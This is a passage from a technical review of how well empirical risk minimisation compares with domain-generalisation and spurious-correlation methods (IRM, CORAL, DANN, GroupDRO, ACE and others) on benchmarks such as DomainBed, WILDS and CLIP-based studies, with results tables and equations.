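The generative classifier scored highest on all five datasets, but its lead varied. On CelebA it beat simple class balancing by half a point. The 47-point gain on Waterbirds is partly due to a weak baseline, since some ERM networks pretrained on ImageNet have scored over 70%. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative models were also more accurate on ordinary test images, and their scores under shift were about as high as that improvement would predict. On CivilComments, their ordinary accuracy was 11 points lower.

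Camelyon17 gives the most interesting result for context shift, because each new hospital is a new domain and the gain over ERM was 12.5 points. Li and colleagues caution that results on this dataset are noisy. Ye and colleagues' ERM networks scored 94.7% on it with a different set-up, so the gain may not hold against a stronger baseline.

In a simulation, a linear generative classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 training examples when the core feature varied little within each class, while logistic regression needed thousands. When the core feature was four times as variable, the generative classifier did consistently worse than logistic regression. It favours features that vary little within a class, which helps only if the core features are among them. Diffusion classifiers are also too slow for most practical uses, because they need many passes through the network for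 every possible label.

### Correlations without exceptions

If every waterbird in training is on water, there are no exceptions to reweight, and the label could refer to either the bird or the background. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) looks for both interpretations by training two classifiers that must agree with the labels on the training data but disagree on some unlabelled images from the new distribution. A few labelled images from that distribution can then show which classifier to keep.

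At each step, ACE finds the $k$ unlabelled images on which the first classifier is most likely to answer 0 while the second answers 1. It calls this set $A$, and the $k$ images for the opposite disagreement $B$. It then trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on these images by minimising

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in A} \left[\ell_1(0, x) + \ell_2(1, x)\right] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in B} \left[\ell_1(1, x) + \ell_2(0, x)\right],$$

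where $\ell_1(y, x)$ is the first classifier's loss if the label of $x$ were $y$, and $\ell_2$ is the same for the second. The rest of the unlabelled images don't enter this loss, so the classifiers remain free to agree on birds in their usual surroundings.

ACE requires the user to set a lower bound on how often bird and background conflict in the new images. Over six datasets with perfect correlations, ACE with a bound of 0.1 did better than two earlier disagreement methods when 10% of the new images had conflicts. A bound of 0.5 did better when at least half of the images had conflicts, but poorly when fewer did. On the ordinary version of Waterbirds, which has exceptions to the correlation, ACE reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.9% with a bound of 0.5 and 53.9% with a bound of 0.1, compared with 51.1% for ERM.

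ACE has more information than ERM because it trains on images from the new distribution. Daniels and colleagues also warn that the classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant. This risk seems greater in a new context, where the unlabelled images differ from the training images in many ways besides the broken correlation.

### Invariant risk minimisation on text

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises a network for using features whose relation to the label changes from one training domain to another. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tested IRM in 2026 on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. In most of the experiments, a shortcut agreed with the label in 70% of texts in one training domain and 90% in the other, and was always misleading at test time.

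When the correlation broke, IRM beat ERM by 6.9 to 58.1 points in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type. On texts that resembled the training data, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM, so its advantage depends on how far the correlation breaks. For one shortcut in the book reviews, ERM scored 81.4% on ordinary texts and 11.7% when the shortcut was always wrong, while IRM scored 75.8% and 67.2%. If the shortcut is wrong in 20% of the ordinary texts, as in training, IRM becomes the better choice once the shortcut is wrong in more than about 27% of texts.

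IRM also did well on a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. After resampling, the profession matched the traditional gender in 99% of examples in one training domain, 80% in the other, and none of the test examples. IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43.4% to 78.8%.

The method was less successful on film reviews with added actors' names, one associated with positive reviews and the other with negative ones. A moderate penalty raised overall accuracy slightly, from 73.9% to 74.5%. A stronger one cut the difference in accuracy between reviews with helpful names and reviews with misleading names from 29.6 points to 5.5, but lowered overall accuracy to 70.4%. The language model probably learned other information about real actors' names during pretraining, and the strong penalty may have discarded some of that too.

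These conditions favour IRM because the experimenters knew the shortcut and built domains in which its strength differed. If the shortcut is equally strong in every domain, IRM cannot detect it and behaves like ERM. The experimenters also trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model, so the results may not hold when the whole network is trained.

### When is it worth replacing ERM?

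If the training data contain exceptions to a correlation that is likely to break badly, group labels are worth collecting. A few hundred may be enough for choosing hyperparameters, and if the whole training set has group labels, even sampling the groups equally can bring a large improvement. Without any group labels, it is sensible to start by balancing the classes, raising the learning rate and selecting models by their worst-class performance. These steps take little extra work, and JTT has not reliably beaten ERM under those conditions.

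If the training data contain no examples that break the spurious correlation, evidence that it is unreliable has to come from domains in which the correlation varies or from unlabelled images of the new setting. ERM may well remain more accurate on average if the correlation will weaken only a little, because the shortcut is still useful.

There is little reason to expect any of these methods to help with attributes that never occurred in training. SubpopBench found almost no improvement, and GroupDRO's objective covers only mixtures of the training groups. The main exception is the generative classifier's result on the new hospital, but the classifier needs to be compared with pretrained networks on more datasets.

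## Do methods designed for new domains beat empirical risk minimisation?

Methods designed for new domains do not reliably beat empirical risk minimisation (ERM). When researchers hold out a whole domain for testing, carefully tuned ERM usually comes within a point or two of these methods. Papers from 2025 and 2026 report gains of 3 or 4 points, but most of the gain disappears when the comparison includes ERM with weight averaging, or when researchers can't use labelled test images to choose the model.

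### Three ways to learn from several domains

ERM pools the training domains and ignores which domain each image came from. Methods for domain generalisation use that information to add a penalty or a constraint. Three of the best known split the network into a feature extractor $\phi$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a last layer $w$, which turns those numbers into a label. The average loss on training domain $d$ is $R_d(w \circ \phi)$, and we assume there are $D$ training domains of equal size.

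CORAL (correlation alignment) penalises differences between the domains' features:

$$\min_{\phi, w} \; \frac{1}{D}\sum_d R_d(w \circ \phi) + \lambda \sum_{d < d'} \left( \lVert \mu_d - \mu_{d'} \rVert^2 + \lVert C_d - C_{d'} \rVert^2 \right).$$

Here $\mu_d$ is the average of the features in domain $d$, $C_d$ is their covariance matrix, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. If one hospital's slides produce larger values of some feature than another's, the penalty pushes the network away from that feature.

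DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) has the same aim but uses a second network $h$, which learns to tell from the features which domain an image came from:

$$\min_{\phi, w} \max_h \; \frac{1}{D}\sum_d R_d(w \circ \phi) - \lambda\, L_{\text{dom}}(h \circ \phi).$$

$L_{\text{dom}}$ is the loss of $h$ when predicting the domain. Training improves $h$'s predictions while changing $\phi$ to make the domain harder to predict. CORAL compares only averages and covariances, whereas DANN responds to any difference that $h$ can detect.

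Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) compares how the features relate to the label:

$$\min_{\phi, w} \; \sum_d R_d(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_d(w' \circ \phi) \ \text{ for every } d.$$

A single last layer $w$ has to be the best one for every training domain. This constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so practical versions penalise the gradient of each domain's loss with respect to $w$, which is zero when $w$ is the best choice for that domain.

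Coloured MNIST shows the difference. In the usual version, a digit's shape predicts its label 75% of the time in every domain. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% at test time. ERM relies mainly on colour because it is right 85% of the time in the pooled training data. Half the digits are red in both training domains, so CORAL and DANN barely penalise features based on colour alone. But the best colour-based classifier is more confident in the first domain, with log-odds of $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$, than in the second, with log-odds of $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$. No single last layer is best for both, so IRM's constraint rules colour out. Shape satisfies the constraint because its log-odds are $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ in both domains.

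Each method makes an assumption about the unseen domain. CORAL and DANN assume that features which look alike in every training domain will also look alike in the new one and keep their relation to the label. This can backfire when class proportions vary between domains. If one camera mostly photographs deer and another mostly foxes, the features that separate deer from foxes also separate the cameras, so the penalty pushes the network to discard them. Conditional DANN, a variant, avoids this by matching the features class by class. IRM assumes only that the relation between features and label will stay the same, but it can't detect a shortcut unless the shortcut's strength varies between the training domains.

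None of these penalties prepares a network for changes in something that never varies in training. If every training domain consists of daylight photographs, for example, the penalties don't help the network handle photographs taken in the dark.

### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for domain generalisation, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM and eight other methods under identical conditions. The comparison used Coloured MNIST, a set of rotated digits, and five image collections: VLCS, PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. Domains in the image collections differ in source, style or camera location.

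In each experiment, they trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out. Every method got 20 random hyperparameter settings. They repeated the whole study twice with new random choices, so that a lucky search would show up as variation between the repeats. In total, they trained 45,900 networks. The table gives average accuracy (%) over the seven datasets under three rules for choosing the model. MMD is another method that matches feature distributions.

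| Method | Validate on the training domains | Validate on each training domain in turn, left out of training | Validate on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

No method beat ERM by more than a point under any rule. ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%) and Office-Home (67.5% against 65.5%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect ERM did better because of a larger network (ResNet-50, while most earlier work used ResNet-18), strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, for the rotated digits, more training data. Because the published results were obtained under different conditions, they don't claim to refute earlier work. The comparison in the table is fair because every method in it had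 the same advantages.

ERM in DomainBed also has assumptions about new domains built in through data augmentation. For the photographs and drawings, the augmentation randomly cropped images, changed their colours and turned a tenth of them grey. A network trained this way learns to rely less on colour, which helps if colour changes between domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features.

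Some methods differed from ERM more on individual datasets than on average. Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains, scored 69.0% on Office-Home, 1.5 points more than ERM. On DomainNet, the largest dataset, IRM scored 35.7% and GroupDRO 33.7%, compared with 41.2% for ERM. Replacing ERM could therefore lower accuracy on one dataset by considerably more than it raised it on another. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed with getting the field to focus on rigorous evaluation.

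### New hospitals and new cameras

Some of these tests are artificial. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that anyone who needed to classify cartoons would probably collect and label a few. The WILDS benchmark has more practical tasks and often many more domains. For its wildlife task, Koh and colleagues trained models on photographs from more than 200 cameras, tuned them on photographs from a second set of cameras and tested them on photographs from a third. ERM's macro F1, which counts rare species as much as common ones, was 47.0 on photographs from familiar cameras and 31.0 on those from new ones. On tissue slides, ERM's accuracy dropped from 93.2% in familiar hospitals to 70.3% in a new one.

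The table shows how three other methods did on the same test sets, with the standard deviation between runs. The third task is to identify which genetic treatment cells from new experimental batches have received. The last row is included for contrast, because all the groups in CivilComments occur in training. Its score is for the worst-scoring group.

| Test | ERM | GroupDRO | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
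| New cameras | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 23.9 ± 2.1 | 32.8 ± 0.1 | 15.1 ± 4.9 |
| New hospital | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 68.4 ± 7.3 | 59.5 ± 7.7 | 64.2 ± 8.1 |
| New batches of cells | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 23.0 ± 0.3 | 28.4 ± 0.3 | 8.2 ± 1.1 |
| CivilComments, familiar groups | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 70.0 ± 2.0 | 65.6 ± 1.3 | 66.3 ± 2.1 |

CORAL's small lead on new cameras is the only improvement over ERM in a new domain. On the cameras and cells, IRM and GroupDRO did worse than ERM by far more than the variation between runs. The hospital results vary too much to rank the methods. On CivilComments, all three methods beat ERM by about 10 points or more, though Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM to their code, which sampled the rarer groups more often. The same methods, tuned the same way, thus helped with familiar groups but mostly reduced performance in new domains.

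These methods therefore did not work even with many training domains. Koh and colleagues were still optimistic, partly because CORAL and GroupDRO were designed for other problems.

### Both kinds of shift in one benchmark

Ye and colleagues used DomainBed's search procedure to compare ERM with 15 other methods, mostly on a ResNet-18. They chose four datasets with mainly diversity shift (PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17) and three with mainly correlation shift. The table includes RSC, which suppresses the features a network relies on most during training, and VREx, which penalises differences in loss between domains.

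| Method | Diversity shift, average | Ranking score | Coloured MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.5 | 0 | 29.9 ± 0.9 | 87.2 ± 0.6 | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 0 |
| RSC | 71.1 | +2 | 28.6 ± 1.5 | 85.9 ± 0.2 | 74.3 ± 1.9 | −1 |
| IRM | 70.3 | −1 | 60.2 ± 2.4 | 85.4 ± 1.2 | 73.3 ± 2.1 | 0 |
| VREx | 70.0 | −1 | 56.3 ± 1.9 | 87.3 ± 0.2 | 71.5 ± 2.3 | +1 |
| MMD | 69.7 | +2 | 50.7 ± 0.1 | 86.0 ± 0.5 | 68.9 ± 1.2 | −1 |
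| DANN | 69.6 | −2 | 24.5 ± 0.8 | 86.0 ± 0.4 | 69.4 ± 1.7 | −3 |
| CORAL | 69.5 | 0 | 30.0 ± 0.5 | 86.3 ± 0.5 | 70.8 ± 1.0 | −1 |
| GroupDRO | 68.9 | −1 | 32.5 ± 0.2 | 87.5 ± 1.1 | 71.0 ± 0.4 | +1 |

No method beat ERM consistently on both kinds of shift. On diversity shift, the best method led ERM by 0.6 points. IRM doubled ERM's accuracy on Coloured MNIST, as the log-odds example would suggest, but it scored lower than ERM on CelebA, and the difference on NICO was within the margin of error. The large gains against correlation shift come entirely from Coloured MNIST. Averaged over CelebA and NICO alone, IRM scored 79.4% and ERM 79.7%.

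Even on the digits, a higher score doesn't always mean that a network learned shape. MMD's 50.7% is about what a network would get by labelling every image the same. It beats ERM only because networks trained with ERM rely on misleading colours.

GroupDRO's gain of 0.3 points on CelebA is much smaller than the 41-point gain in worst-group accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues reported. However, the two results use different measures, and GroupDRO's groups here were the training domains, as in Spawrious, rather than combinations of label and attribute.

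For the ranking score, a method gets +1 on a dataset if its accuracy is above ERM's error bar, −1 if it is below and 0 if it is within. The scores are then added up. This has two weaknesses:

- **The size of a difference doesn't count.** MMD was 4.3 points behind ERM on Terra Incognita, which cost it one point. It made up for this with leads of 0.2 on PACS, 0.5 on Office-Home and 0.2 on Camelyon17, so it scored +2 despite having a lower average than ERM.
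- **Only ERM's error bar counts.** ERM scored 81.5 ± 0.0 on PACS, so CORAL's 81.6 ± 0.6 earned +1. If a method were exactly as good as ERM, with independent and normally distributed errors of the same size, it would still get +1 or −1 on about 48% of datasets.

Ye and colleagues say that the score shows only relative robustness and doesn't prove one method better than another. Most scores in the table are too small even to rank the methods.

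### How model selection decides the winner

IRM's success on Coloured MNIST depends on how researchers choose the model. The table gives DomainBed's results under its three model-selection rules. Each result is an average over three test domains, so it isn't comparable with the figures from Ye and colleagues.

| Validation images | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| From the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 |
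| From each training domain in turn, left out of training | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| From the test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 |

With the first rule, the validation images have the same correlation between colour and label as the training images, so networks that use colour score higher on them. IRM may well produce a network that ignores colour, but the rule will reject it because its validation score is lower. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives this as a major reason why many methods score lower in DomainBed than in their original papers.

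Validating on the test domain solves the problem but requires labelled test images, which by assumption nobody has. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited each method to 20 evaluations on the test domain and still didn't consider this a valid way to compare methods. Ye and colleagues used test-domain validation for Coloured MNIST and CelebA, arguing that the training domains are misleading when a correlation breaks. So only someone with labelled test images could get IRM's 30-point lead over ERM on Coloured MNIST, and they could also use those images to retrain ERM's last layer, as in deep feature reweighting.

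The choice of rule can also change which method does better on average. In DomainBed, IRM's average was 1.0 point below ERM's with validation on the training domains and 0.3 points above it with validation on the test domain. Without Coloured MNIST, IRM's average would be 1.8 points below ERM's even with validation on the test domain.

Model selection also matters when the context is new. On Terra Incognita, validating on the test camera's images raised ERM's score from 47.2% to 52.7%. No other method beat ERM by nearly as much as 5.5 points on that dataset when both were selected by the same rule.

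### Matching gradients

The newer methods have more elaborate ways of using the domains. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, start from the idea that a training step which helps every known domain is likelier to help an unknown one. Their method, POGM, repeats four steps:

1. Copy the network once for each training domain, train each copy briefly on its own domain, and record the change in its parameters, $h_i$.
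2. Average these changes to get $h_{\text{ERM}}$, which approximates the step that ERM would take.
3. Find the mixture $h_\pi = \sum_i \pi_i h_i$ that minimises $h_\pi \cdot h_{\text{ERM}} + \sqrt{\kappa}\,\lVert h_{\text{ERM}} \rVert \lVert h_\pi \rVert$. This favours the domains that agree least with the average.
4. Move the original network in the direction $h_{\text{ERM}} + \kappa \frac{\lVert h_{\text{ERM}} \rVert}{\lVert h_\pi \rVert} h_\pi$.

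The parameter $\kappa$ controls how far the method may depart from ERM, and at $\kappa = 0$ the two are the same.

Over DomainBed's seven datasets, POGM averaged 71.7% and ERM 68.7%. POGM's leads on individual datasets were mostly well outside the error bars. On VLCS, for example, it scored 82.0 ± 0.1 against ERM's 77.6 ± 0.3. Each method got 20 hyperparameter settings and three trials. But Do and colleagues chose the models by validating on the test domain.

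POGM's results in tests of individual hyperparameters show how much the choice of validation data matters. The setting that did best with training-domain validation averaged 66.9%, while the same setting averaged 70.5% with test-domain validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported 67.0% for ERM in DomainBed with training-domain validation. Each POGM test fixed one hyperparameter, so a full search might have done a little better, but there is no sign of a 3-point advantage over ERM. POGM still led ERM by about 2 points on VLCS.

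### Changing class frequencies and appearances

Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, address the problem of the deer and foxes. A new domain can change both how common each class is and what its members look like. Their method, RC-Align, treats each training domain in turn as the unseen one:

1. Set one training domain aside.
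2. Take a temporary training step on the others. Besides the usual loss, this step uses an alignment loss that pulls each image's features towards the average for its class in other domains and away from the averages for other classes.
3. Measure the loss of the adjusted network on the domain set aside, and change the original parameters to reduce it.

The temporary step also trains on blends of features from different domains. The table gives accuracy in per cent with validation on the training domains. SWAD, a form of weight averaging, trains the network by ERM and uses the average of its parameters over many training steps. PCL is an earlier method that pulls together the features of images with the same label.

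| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 86.2 | 78.8 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 70.3 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| PCL | 88.7 | 78.0 | 71.6 | 52.1 | 72.6 |
| RC-Align | 87.5 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 52.6 | 73.0 |

RC-Align beats plain ERM by 4.1 points, but it beats SWAD, which needs no domain labels, by only 1.0 and PCL by 0.4. The table has no error bars, and Yeom and colleagues took baseline figures from earlier papers, so the smaller leads could easily be noise. RC-Align also takes 45% longer to train than ERM and has more hyperparameters to tune. On VLCS, adding just the alignment loss to ERM raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.6%, more than half of the full method's gain.

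The theory behind the method is weaker than it looks. Yeom and colleagues prove that the alignment loss helps to bound the distance between a class's features in different domains. But the bound also includes the diameter of the feature space. Two distributions in that space can never be further apart than that, so the bound holds for every network, however badly it generalises.

RC-Align also beat ERM on versions of these datasets in which class frequencies differ sharply between domains. On PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, its lead was smaller than on the standard versions. Its lead was larger only on Terra Incognita, where RC-Align scored 83.9 ± 0.1 and ERM scored 75.3 ± 0.3. CRT, which retrains only the last layer on balanced classes, scored 81.6 ± 0.1 there, so correcting the class imbalance could achieve most of RC-Align's gain over ERM.

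### Hiding the shift from a detector

Most methods for new domains need someone to divide the training data into domains. Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, uses the order in which people collected the data instead. A detector goes through the training examples in that order and bets that their distribution is changing. If the features reveal a change, such as a new table colour halfway through, the detector's winnings grow. Training minimises

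$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t + \lambda\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the ordinary loss on example $t$ and $S_t$ is the detector's capital after that example. The network thus learns features that keep the winnings low.

When the colour correlation in Coloured MNIST changed halfway through training, the method did about as well as IRM, even though it wasn't given the time of the change. It also helped a simulated robot place a block in a bowl when the colours of the table and bowl were new. The robot had trained on 300 demonstrations with three colour combinations, and ERM's success rate fell sharply on the new one.

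These are small tests, and the results depend on tuning. In a toy problem where 75% is the best possible score without using the shortcut, average test accuracy ranged from 51% to 72% across hyperparameter settings. The average was 63% at the settings used in the main experiment, although accuracy in that experiment was close to 75%.

Majumdar also explains that the method should fail when the training data don't vary in the ways that matter later. The demonstrations varied only the amounts of blue and green, so a network could satisfy the detector and still respond badly to red. CORAL, DANN and IRM have the same limitation.

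### Newer baselines and re-evaluations

The most recent independent comparison, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), tested training objectives on phone sensor data rather than images, with networks trained from scratch. No objective significantly beat ERM overall in either of two settings, and several did significantly worse in one of them. The best alternative was ERM++, a more thoroughly tuned version of ERM, but its gain of 0.8 points was not significant. Across the hyperparameters tested, it beat plain ERM in only 52.9% of runs.

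ERM++ has done better on images, where its additional tuning was enough to beat earlier ERM baselines and all recent specialised methods on DomainBed, according to a result quoted in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025). That result comes from the developers of ERM++, so it is less independent than the phone study.

The choice of ERM baseline can also reverse a comparison. On DomainNet, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported 41.2% for ERM and 41.8% for CORAL. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) lists a similar 41.5% for CORAL but 44.0% for ERM. On Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues reported 70.3% for ERM, while Ye and colleagues, who used networks pretrained on ImageNet, reported 94.7%. Both differences between ERM baselines are larger than most of the gains reported for new methods.

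### A strong baseline, weak benchmarks or a real limit?

All three help explain why ERM compares so well with newer methods, but the strength of the baseline explains most of the disappointing comparisons. Better networks, augmentation, tuning and weight averaging help ERM as much as they help other methods, but researchers often apply them to a new method and not to its ERM baseline. SWAD, a form of weight averaging, accounts for 3.1 of the 4.1 points between ERM and RC-Align.

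The benchmarks are also poor at revealing an advantage. Many have only three training domains, too few to show reliably what stays constant. They also usually report average accuracy, which favours ERM. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares a classifier that has an error of 30% in every domain with one that has no errors in half of the domains and an error of 50% in the rest. ERM picks the second because its average error is only 25%, although the first is much better in the worst domain. A method that picked the first would rank lower on most leaderboards. Still, weak benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because the specialised methods did no better than ERM in WILDS even when the domains were hundreds of cameras.

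The main limit is the information available in the training domains. Each method assumes that something will stay constant in the new domain, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that nobody can test such an assumption in advance. The networks themselves seem capable of higher accuracy. When Koh and colleagues included some data from the new domains in training, accuracy rose from 29.9% to 39.8% on the new batches of cells and from 49.6% to 63.3% at finding wheat heads in new countries.

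ERM is also provably not the best choice in some cases. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* shows that if the right prediction for the same input differs between domains, a model that uses information about the domain can do better than one trained on pooled data. This could matter for medical tests whose meaning varies between hospitals, but it matters less for photographs of animals, because the correct label doesn't depend on where the photograph was taken.

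For photographs, more varied training data, such as the extra sets of materials in Madan and colleagues' experiments, have so far helped much more than a new training objective.

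## How much do pretraining and scale help with each kind of shift?

Pretraining helps much more with new contexts than with broken correlations. A network is usually pretrained, meaning it trains on a large, general collection of images before it trains on the task at hand. For years that collection was ImageNet, but CLIP and similar models train on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web.

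Pretraining could help in a new context in two ways. It could teach the network better features, such as a representation of a dog's shape that works in any light. Or the pretraining data could already include the "new" context, which would then be new only to the final stage of training. In the second case, a good test score doesn't show that the network can generalise to a context it has never encountered, though this may not matter to someone who just needs an accurate classifier.

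### Why the starting point matters more in a new context

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, treat pretraining as a choice of starting weights. They prove that if a linear classifier starts from weights $w_{\text{init}}$ and trains by gradient descent on the logistic loss, it ends at

$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}.$$

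The first term depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the starting weights outside $W$, the space of directions in which the training inputs vary.

Suppose a classifier uses shape, location and darkness to tell cats from dogs, with a positive score meaning cat. Every training photograph was taken in daylight, so darkness is always zero. Training gives shape a weight of 2 and location a weight of 1, whatever their starting values. A cat with an unclear shape (0.4) outdoors ($-1$) therefore scores $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$ and is classified as a dog, with or without pretraining. The weight on darkness doesn't change during this training because its input is always zero. If that weight started at $-4$ by chance, a clear indoor cat at night scores $2 + 1 - 4 = -1$ and is also misclassified. If pretraining had brought the weight close to zero, the cat would score about 3.

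The theorem assumes that the loss has a minimum, which rules out data that the classifier can separate perfectly. Deep networks can usually separate their training data, so their starting point may also matter for familiar inputs.

To test the idea on deep networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict, judging by models trained from scratch. They altered ImageNet in four ways. In one, a colour tint stopped matching the label, and in another, the class proportions changed. Neither shift introduced anything new at test time, and pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to either. They had substantial effective robustness to the other two shifts, in which the test images had tints that were absent from training or were upside down.

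Existing test sets gave similar results. On ImageNet-V2, whose photographs look like the originals, none of 55 pretrained models beat the prediction by more than 1.8 points, but on sketches some beat it by a lot. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also split the sketches and other renditions into images that could pass for ImageNet photographs and images that couldn't, and found that pretraining helped much more with the second group.

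### Removing sketches and paintings from CLIP's training data

In 2022, training on captioned images seemed as if it might have solved much of the problem. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) counted a model as robust if it was accurate on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy under natural shifts. Only three models qualified, including a large version of CLIP, and all three had trained on at least 400 million captioned images. SEER, which trained on a billion images without captions, kept 68% of its ImageNet accuracy.

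Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, asked how much of this came from sketches and paintings in the training data. An earlier study had removed images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the images left in that study were renditions, so the style itself was still familiar. The new experiment removed the whole style:

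1. The team labelled 19,000 images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers.
2. They kept only images that a classifier identified as natural with 98% precision, which left 57 million.
3. They trained CLIP from scratch on these, and on other sets of the same size that included renditions.
4. They tested the models on well-known test sets, after removing images of the wrong style from those too.

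| Training images (57 million in each set) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half and slightly raised accuracy on natural images. The accuracy ratio between the natural-only and random-sample models was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more natural images would probably not close the gap.

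Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what they learned from photographs did carry over. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their case when they conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalisation. On the other hand, a precision of 98% means that up to about a million of the "natural" images may not have been natural, so a perfectly clean set might have given an even lower score.

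The experiment also concerns style, which changes how the object itself looks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same result for other domains but did not test any, so we don't know how CLIP would do if, for example, its training data contained no night-time photographs.

### The Alignment Hypothesis

Nobody can retrain a large model for every context of interest. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, instead estimate how well pretraining has already covered each test image. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and training gives an image and its caption similar lists of numbers. If $f(x)$ is the list for an image and $g(t)$ is the list for the text "a photo of a dog", with the correct label filled in, the alignment score is the cosine of the angle between them:

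$$\text{AlignmentScore}(x, t) = \frac{\langle f(x), g(t) \rangle}{\lVert f(x) \rVert \, \lVert g(t) \rVert}.$$

The Alignment Hypothesis is that a model will classify a test image correctly after fine-tuning on other domains if and only if this score was already high before fine-tuning. Teterwak and colleagues tested this on five DomainBed datasets and found that accuracy was close to zero for the lowest scores and close to perfect for the highest. A simpler measure, the similarity between the test image and its nearest neighbour in LAION, predicted accuracy much less well. So besides seeing similar images in pretraining, the model had to learn to connect them with the right word.

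They used the score to divide the test images:

- **Below 0.15:** discarded, because too many of the labels were wrong.
- **0.15 to 0.21:** "out-of-pretraining", released as DomainBed-OOP.
- **0.21 to 0.40:** "in-pretraining", or DomainBed-IP.
- **Above 0.40:** discarded, because the image often contained the label as written text.

Accuracy began to rise steeply at the cut-off of 0.21, which Teterwak and colleagues admit is somewhat subjective. They then trained each method on the full training domains, starting from the same CLIP model, and scored the two groups of test images separately. In the table, zero-shot means using CLIP without fine-tuning to choose the label whose text best matches the image. MPA averages the network's weights over the later part of training, MIRO keeps its features close to CLIP's, and CLIPood keeps both its weights and its outputs close to CLIP's. The upper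 bound comes from a model also trained on images from the test domain.

| Method | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining | Terra Incognita, out-of-pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.0 | 48.1 | 4.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 16.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 16.0 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 | 21.0 |
| MPA | 79.8 | 53.0 | 22.2 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 | 18.5 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 19.9 |
| MIRO and MPA together | 84.1 | 57.2 | 24.9 |
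| Upper bound | 91.0 | 75.8 | 83.2 |

Every method did far worse on the out-of-pretraining images. CLIPood closed 68% of the gap between ERM and the upper bound on in-pretraining images, but only 35% on out-of-pretraining images. Teterwak and colleagues take this as a sign that current methods mostly use what the network already learned in pretraining, and learn few new general features from the training domains.

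However, "out-of-pretraining" images may be hard for reasons other than lying outside the pretraining data. Zero-shot CLIP classifies images by comparing the same similarities used for the score, so a low score for the correct label selects images that this model tends to misclassify. On Terra Incognita, its accuracy on them was 4.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Some are hard because the object is small. Cars in the out-of-pretraining group often stood in front of historical buildings, and in every dataset except Terra Incognita, larger objects tended to have higher scores. Even the upper bound was 15 points lower on this group.

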